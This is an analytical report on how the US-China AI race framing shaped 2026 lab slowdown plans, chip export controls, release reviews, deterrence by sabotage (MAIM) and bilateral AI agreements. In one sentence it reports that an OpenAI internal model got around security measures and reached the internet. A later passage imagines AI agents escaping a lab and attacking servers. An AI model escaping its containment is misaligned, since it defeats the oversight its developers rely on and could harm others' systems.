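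He wrote that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage or the United States' lead. The second step addresses the fear of American rivals, and the third the fear of China. However, the chip controls could make the third step harder, because China may have less reason to join a pause if it has fallen far behind.

Other executives responded within days. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. That month it also delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security measures and gained access to the internet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft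 also supported Amodei, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed (Parekh, 2026, in his newsletter *AI*).

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy believes Amodei's plan would hurt the United States' chances of doing either, and notes that users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. The concern about open weights is fair, because American labs could not release their strongest models openly under rules that require a recall. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not restrict smaller open models.

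The worry about losing the race to superintelligence depends on how much of its lead the United States would give up by slowing down. The Substack essay *America First* considers whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. The 2026 estimates of China's lag do not support so strong a claim for a pause of more than a few months.

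In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects from the other direction. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan helps Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government places them in banks and can impose fines. An evaluator at Anthropic might sit beside employees who earn several times as much and eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

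### What Anthropic has carried out

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, answered part of Karpf's objection by calling for a law. It would require companies to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government, or testers it licensed, could block training and release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and stop companies from passing set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

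The essay also described steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Step | What Anthropic says it is doing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Giving outsiders access like an employee's | Work has begun |
| Delay to the next model | Moving the start of pretraining from November to January | In effect, and Anthropic may extend it |
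| Release of new frontier models | Holding back general release until its systems for detecting misuse improve | In effect |
| Waiting period | Not using a new frontier model for 14 days to make later models more capable | Applies when Anthropic next trains such a model |
| Staff | Moving capability researchers to safety and security | Dozens moved, and more than 100 others moving |
| Security | Restricting access to the computers that hold its most sensitive models | More than 18,000 security problems found and fixed |

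The waiting period is the clearest case of Anthropic doing less alone than it asks of everyone. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but the company's own is 14 days, during which staff may still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic can also improve models it has already pretrained during its delay to pretraining, although it will have fewer people to do so after moving staff.

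Karpf's doubts about independence still apply to these steps. Anthropic decides how much the evaluators see, and it redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative in its autumn review. In January, Anthropic will also decide for itself whether its safety work has come far enough. Karpf had complained that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale, which went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion.

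The industry has done less about the second step of the September plan. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence that would change over time, and a White House accord has encouraged companies to accept outside evaluators. But the two companies have only made separate proposals, and the labs have yet to settle what limit would apply or who would enforce it.

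Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in the autumn, before China had agreed to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the race with China makes it impossible for American labs to slow down. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurts their competitive position, but they accepted some of that harm when the danger seemed serious enough. Anthropic's delay came nine months after it removed its promise to pause, so a company can act more or less cautiously than its written policy suggests.

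Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. The shares may have risen for other reasons, since Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend about a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Six weeks is also a small sacrifice for a company that believes it is ahead. If OpenAI or Google released a clearly stronger model before January, Anthropic would have to choose between extending its delay and catching up. Under the rule City AM described in February, a company that no longer leads doesn't have to wait.

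## How the race framing shapes policy in Washington and Beijing

AI companies can delay their own models, but governments decide which chips China may buy and whether anyone has to test a model before its release. American officials have cited the race with China as a reason both to remove rules and to control releases. They have also used it to justify both selling advanced chips to China and withholding them. Chinese leaders also call AI a contest, but the policy they tie most firmly to that contest is ending China's dependence on American technology.

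### Two different races in Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It recommended multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, describes another kind of race, one that a country could win without building superintelligence. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the plan assumes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits for decades. Under the plan, private companies build the models, while the government removes obstacles, speeds up construction and helps to sell American AI abroad.

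The difference matters for safety because developers in the race models cut corners when losing would be terrible. Coming second in a contest over market share means losing income and influence, so enmity should be fairly low. But President Trump has called technological dominance a national security imperative, which makes a commercial defeat sound like a military one.

By the Wilson Center's count, the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54 by 27 August 2026. Another nine were in progress, and there was too little public information to check the remaining 33. "Completed" means that an agency had produced the guidance, programme or other document the plan asked for, whether or not this had achieved results.

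| Area | What agencies had done | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres on federal land | Chosen four sites for a first round | A finished data centre |
| Electricity grid | Offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades | New transmission capacity |
| AI exports | Received 78 applications to an export programme | A publicly named export package |
| Model evaluation | Tested DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models | Evidence that agencies use the findings |
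| Screening of DNA orders | Kept the 2024 screening rules for federally funded research | The stronger enforcement that the plan requested |

The administration moved faster against state AI laws than on power infrastructure, because suing a state takes less time than building a power line. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying laws to challenge, and a month later the Justice Department created a task force to fight them in court.

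### Selling chips to the rival

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the limits. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running models. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications for these sales case by case. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

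US officials approved far more AI chips for China than it received. House committee records show licences for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals...* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information). Yet *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October.

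Policy tightened again in mid-November, as Trump prepared for more talks with Xi (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)). A new rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) announced it, but credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out two main changes, in force since 19 November:

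- A data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. She did not explain why. As of early December, US policy allowed some H200 sales to China, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips. The United States had also tightened its rule on rented chips.

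The race framing alone cannot explain these reversals, because both sides of the argument use it. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". His opponents wanted to deny Chinese labs computing power and preserve the American lead, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lobbying, diplomacy and money help explain which side prevailed. The sales followed a summit and months of lobbying by Huang, and the tariff would have raised about $600 million on the autumn quarter's sales if it applied to the full price.

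The loosening also shows that the administration gave little weight to the strongest version of the race, in which the first country with superintelligence would rule the others. A government that expected this outcome would have little reason to sell its rival the hardware to build superintelligence, even with a 25 percent tariff. The sales make more sense if the race is for market share.

### Whether removing rules helps to win

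In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, argued more generally in a hearing announcement that year that America should "outrace" China "in innovation" and avoid European-style rules.

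In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation considerably, and the lead is worth more than the safety given up for it. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

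The American lead has lasted better than Abiri suggests. As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites the fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in 13 months. But percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, and Chinese models still trailed by seven months on average up to the end of 2025. A follower can copy every advance within months and never catch up, because the leader keeps advancing. Abiri's point about safety still holds, because if a careless release gives criminals a dangerous tool, the harm can continue long after the United States has lost its few months of exclusive use.

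Abiri relies heavily on environmental law when he discusses how rules affect competitiveness. He cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. But carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, while an AI lead lasts months, so even a small delay might matter. If a lab stopped all work during a 30-day government review, it would lose about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and a 90-day review would take more than two fifths. In practice, a lab can train its next model while the government tests the last one. The lab then mainly loses sales, and its technical lead shrinks much less.

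Abiri's third argument is that deregulation damages security. He says it makes cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation easier in the near term, then weakens barriers to biological weapons, and eventually leads countries to deploy AGI they can't control. This is his best argument, although it depends on whether particular rules would reduce those dangers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA probably would reduce the danger from biological weapons. The Action Plan asked for stronger enforcement of this screening, but a year later the Wilson Center found no sign that enforcement had become stronger. Since the screening would not slow any AI lab, competition with China can't be the only reason that safety rules lag.

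Critics of regulation reply that American rules slow only American companies. The risk consultancy RANE argued in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) that the government's limits on model releases could "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing and selling competing models. The argument is more convincing about sales than about development. A foreign bank that cannot get an American model may adopt a Chinese one and keep it. A short delay before release does much less to help a Chinese lab build a better model, and may even deprive the lab of American model outputs to learn from.

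### The state takes control of releases

The limits that RANE criticised came from an administration that had promised to get out of the industry's way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking computer systems. The White House drafted an order on testing such models and invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in May. It cancelled the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks campaigned against the draft overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump explained he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

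He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, based on the agency's classified tests of cyber capability. Developers and officials then choose together which partners get early access. The order calls the arrangement voluntary and states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit.

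The president could not have required a licence through this order anyway. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that he would have needed a new law or an existing statute, and the order invokes neither. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch.

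Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". He argues that a company which has watched the government shut down a rival's models isn't free to refuse a request (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Technology journalist Timothy B. Lee reached the same view in June (*The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). CNBC reported that a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Citing two people familiar with the matter, it also reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models first.

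Officials finished the detailed testing framework by 1 August, as the order required. Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the document, and that leading labs had not seen the details before a briefing. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

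Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models. It would probably apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Exempting open models is backwards for security, because a company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. The exemption is easier to understand as a way to help American developers compete with cheap Chinese open models.

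Conner's description fits those three companies fairly well, since each would take a large risk by ignoring the government, but it does not fit the rest of the industry. OpenAI's known delay was short, at 12 days from limited preview to approval. The secrecy may be a bigger problem than the delay. Conner points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's product while a favoured competitor released its own. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise warns that a government that vets models before release can demand other concessions in exchange.

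The language of this intervention came from the race framing. The order promises to protect American technology from adversaries and to strengthen "global AI dominance". But the immediate cause was a model that could help any competent criminal, whatever China did. The framing may better explain why the response was improvised. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, so nobody had hired experts or prepared for them. PYMNTS quoted him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

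### Trump's answer to the call for a slowdown

Dario Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, and Trump responded the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted there could be some guardrails but gave no details, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things that would not happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

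Trump also suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks. Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim, but he has the leader give up part of its lead to work on safety. Trump did not say how far ahead the United States would need to be to do that. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation, so it was unlikely to decide the matter for him.

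Sixteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The name reflects another order he signed that day, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

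1. Monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Give an independent committee of the board responsibility for overseeing the whole arrangement.

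The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The third commitment resembles a weaker version of Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and the text mentions no penalties, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

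None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may build stronger models. That is probably why Amodei, who wants a slowdown, and Huang, who opposes one, could both sign. The accord also let Trump respond to public worry about AI without accepting a rule that might endanger the United States' lead. The signatories did agree that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### China's chips and rules

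Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned that AI also brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". His statements express both competitive ambition and concern about safety, but China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip shows more clearly which goals its government puts first.

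After Washington allowed sales of H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted them, even though Chinese labs were short of computing power. By November, around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

By autumn 2026, the Chinese government was keeping more H200 chips out of China than American officials were. A state trying to reach superintelligence first would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it expects a long contest and wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, even if that makes their models worse for a few years. It might also have been holding out for better chips or using import approvals as a bargaining tool.

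China's domestic rules are stricter than the race framing would predict. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and follow "core socialist values". But regulators softened the draft before adopting it, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. Reuters called the final version "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, thinks China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

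Both governments now review some AI before the public can use it, but they look for different things.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary framework under an executive order | Binding national rules |
| What it covers | Closed models with the strongest hacking ability | AI services offered to the public |
| Main concern | Cyberattacks | Political content and security |
| Are the rules public? | No | Yes |

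China's rules apply to public services, so they put little pressure on a lab to examine a powerful model that it uses only internally. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's standards bodies, published in September 2025, includes the risk that people lose control of AI, but it is guidance and does not oblige a lab to stop. China also requires labels on AI-generated content. These rules contradict the claim that China has no AI regulation to slow it down, though much of the burden comes from censorship, which does little to make advanced AI safer.

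China presents itself abroad as the country that wants shared rules for AI. In October 2023, Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to block other countries' AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House released a plan to win the race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Many countries may find the idea attractive, and it would also serve China's interests by making American export controls look illegitimate.

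The same complaint shaped Beijing's answer to Amodei's September essay, which asked for eventual coordination with China but also urged Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and to crack down on its use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

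Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as if it were White House policy. Part of the post became policy two months later, when the November rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The government may well have been planning the rule before Amodei wrote, and there is no evidence that he caused it. But an official in Beijing who had read the post as a preview of American policy would feel vindicated. Xiang's criticism also raises a real difficulty for Amodei, who needs China to believe that a pause would not be a way to keep it behind.

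### Did American controls cause China's choices?

China's wish for self-reliance predates American controls on AI chips. In 2017, the State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Xi gave his order about core technologies a year later. Washington began restricting AI chips only in 2022.

The controls probably sped up the effort. Without them, Chinese companies could have kept buying Nvidia's better chips, and Huawei would have had fewer customers to pay for its development. Chinese officials also began to describe the problem differently. In July 2023, nine months after the first controls, China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of maliciously obstructing other countries' technology. The link between the controls and China's domestic rules is weaker. Regulators softened the generative AI measures that same month, but the government would have had reason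 to do so anyway if it wanted a new industry to grow. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial because the government makes policy in private.

The H200 sales offer a rough test of whether the controls alone explain China's pursuit of self-reliance. If they did, relaxing them should have weakened the policy, but Beijing restricted imports after Washington allowed the sales. This suggests that China wanted its own chips regardless. It could also mean that the controls had already convinced Chinese leaders that access to American chips depends on decisions in Washington, and that a temporary licence would not change their minds.

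Washington faces a trade-off on chip controls. Tighter controls limit what Chinese labs can train now, but give China more reason to build a chip industry that later controls cannot reach. Looser controls might slow that industry if China bought American chips, but in 2026 it mostly chose not to. The November rule strengthened the case for not buying them. It took effect three days after officials filed it, and could cut off a Chinese company that had rented American chips in Malaysia, but did not affect one that ran on Huawei's chips at home.

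## Threats and agreements between the two leading powers

Building a domestic chip industry prepares a country for a contest that lasts years. If China's leaders believed that the United States was only months from superintelligence, they would need a faster response, because new chip plants would come too late. American leaders would face the same problem if China were ahead.

### What a trailing power can do

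The trailing power could try to catch up by putting its best chips and researchers into one project. It could steal the leader's models, though it would need enough chips to run them. It could sabotage the leader's work, for example by corrupting training data, or it could bomb data centres, power stations or chip plants. It could also offer the leader something in return for a slowdown or a share of the benefits.

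Bargaining would do the least damage, but promises are hard to trust when power is about to shift. James Fearon described this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, each could expect to gain 50 but lose 20 to damage, so China should accept any deal worth more than 30. The United States might offer 40. But if superintelligence later reduced China's expected gain from fighting to 5, the United States would have little reason to keep giving it 40. China can foresee this, so it might fight now even though both sides would prefer a deal that lasted.

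Aschenbrenner proposes sharing the benefits of superintelligence with China, but the shift in power that superintelligence brings would tempt the leading country to break that promise. An agreement to limit AI itself should last longer because it prevents that shift. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help countries make binding commitments and monitor arms control, but a country that fears its rival's AGI needs those commitments before AGI exists.

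### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to create stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, because the rival could use a controlled system to dominate everyone else, and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded, and knowing this should deter anyone from starting.

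"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects to stop it from gaining dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state could begin with spying and secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The paper recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

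Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, so neither side has to act while the other holds back, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, while the evidence is still incomplete. The MAIM threat keeps the peace only if each state can see what the other is doing and has a believable way to stop it. Both must also know which activity would provoke an attack, and the attack must not grow into a larger war.

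Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that governments can see enough of each other's AI work for mutual sabotage to succeed. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. If a government has a 20 percent chance each month of detecting a secret project, it has a 93 percent chance of detecting one that lasts a year, but only about an even chance for one that lasts three months. Spies could improve those odds, since AI labs employ thousands of people and few labs could keep out a determined state. Better security at American labs would protect their models from theft but also leave China less certain about what the labs were doing.

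RAND's reply, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), questions whether a state could count on disabling a rival's project, especially one spread over many sites. If a project used ten sites and each attack had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of disabling all ten would be 11 percent. Unlike a nuclear first strike, though, sabotage doesn't have to be perfect. The attacker would disable an average of eight sites, which would slow most projects considerably.

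Even if sabotage delays a rival's AI project, the delay may not be enough. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. An AI lab can keep copies of its models elsewhere and resume training when it finds more chips, so an attacker might have to strike repeatedly. Cyberattacks are also hard to use as threats, because a rival can't be deterred by a weapon it doesn't know about, but if it learns how the weapon works, it can repair the weakness it exploits. The leader's AI may also be the best at finding such weaknesses, which would make the threat least reliable when the leader was furthest ahead.

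*Refining MAIM* (Abecassis, 2025) argues that the red line has to be clear, and early enough to leave time for a response. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that automates AI research, but that automation is happening gradually. In autumn 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and no government is known to have threatened its data centres. If developers pass one possible line after another without consequences, they have little reason to believe the next warning.

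Nuclear deterrence also worked with vague red lines. NATO never said exactly which Soviet attacks on West Germany would bring a nuclear response. But tanks crossing a border would have been rare and obvious, while AI labs improve their models every month. A breach of a limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to recognise than a general "bid for dominance".

Keeping the conflict small may be hardest of all. A cyberattack on a commercial data centre could also disable the hospitals and banks that rent its computers. A government might treat a missile strike on its territory as the start of a war, even if the target were a remote data centre. Secret sabotage also makes accidents more dangerous, because a lab whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may suspect an enemy.

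MAIM plausibly explains why a state would want to stop a rival, but it is much less convincing as a way to keep the peace. Inspections and an agreed limit on training would address two of its main weaknesses, because inspections would let each side see more of the other's AI development and the limit would give both the same red line.

### Whether a rival would attack first

A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects its position to get worse. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, who studied this danger in a race for advanced AI in 2025, consider such an attack unlikely but possible. A simple comparison shows why it would take unusual confidence. Ignoring other costs, an attack is worth the risk only if

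*q* × *s* × *D* > *r* × *N*.

Here *q* is the chance that the rival would otherwise become dominant, and *s* is the share of that chance that the attack removes. *D* is the harm of being dominated, *r* is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and *N* is the harm of that war. Suppose *q* is 50 percent, *s* is 40 percent and nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination. The attack is then worthwhile only if it carries less than a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If *q* is instead 10 percent, the limit falls to 2 percent.

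An attack becomes more tempting as *q* or *D* rises. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion would raise *q*. Talk of permanent American supremacy would raise *D*, while a secure nuclear arsenal lowers it. Race framing can therefore increase the danger of an attack even if it doesn't change the technology.

History mostly suggests restraint between nuclear powers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit to a larger, secret weapons programme, so even an attack that destroys its target can increase the danger. These cases are an imperfect guide because nobody expected Iraq or China to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues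 add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### Why Taiwan's chip plants matter

Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Its plants depend on imported fuel, materials and machine parts, so a blockade could stop production without damaging the plants. Attacking them or cutting off their supplies would hurt the American AI industry without a strike on the American mainland, but it could still bring the United States into a war.

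An attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American project that was nearly finished, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. An attack would do more to stop a lead from growing over several years. Suppose the United States has five units of compute and China has one, and both double every year. After three years, the United States would have 40 and China eight. Now suppose that Taiwan's production stops from the start, the United States finds no other supplier, and China adds one unit a year from its own plants. After three years, the United States would still have five units and China would have four.

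Export controls make this worse in one respect, because the less China can buy from Taiwan's plants, the less it loses if they close. China would still suffer from a war and the damage to world trade, and its leaders have reasons for wanting Taiwan that long predate AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States make more of its advanced chips at home, which would reduce the damage from a blockade but might make Taiwan worry that Washington had less reason to defend it.

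### What the two governments agreed in 2026

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also lists a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two armed forces would conclude as soon as possible.

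The White House announced the same dialogue and channel in its fact sheet. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the fact sheet also reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses SI for AI in general, so an "SI incident" doesn't have to involve a system far more capable than people.

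If AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese servers, for example, Washington could use such a channel to warn Beijing before anyone mistook the accident for an act of war. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

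Trump set limits on cooperation the day after the visit ended, telling reporters on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described his position the same way on 2 October. His refusal didn't cancel the September agreement, because a country can keep a hotline to a rival without sharing research, but it made a joint limit on development unlikely while he believed the American lead was large.

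The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At the same gathering he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention guardrails. It also reports that Xi warned the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said Washington does not support Taiwanese independence.

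The claim about military AI came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This wording is narrower and might not cover a small drone attack or a cyberattack. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no agreement on military decisions, only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control.

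| Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September texts |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September texts |
| Military crisis memorandum | Chinese September text, as something still to conclude |
| AI under human control | Chinese account of Shenzhen, as Xi's statement |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's spoken remarks |

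Even a written rule on human involvement would need to define "involvement". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is involved, but may have no real control. Rendall and colleagues warn that commanders could rely too heavily on AI's judgement in a crisis. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

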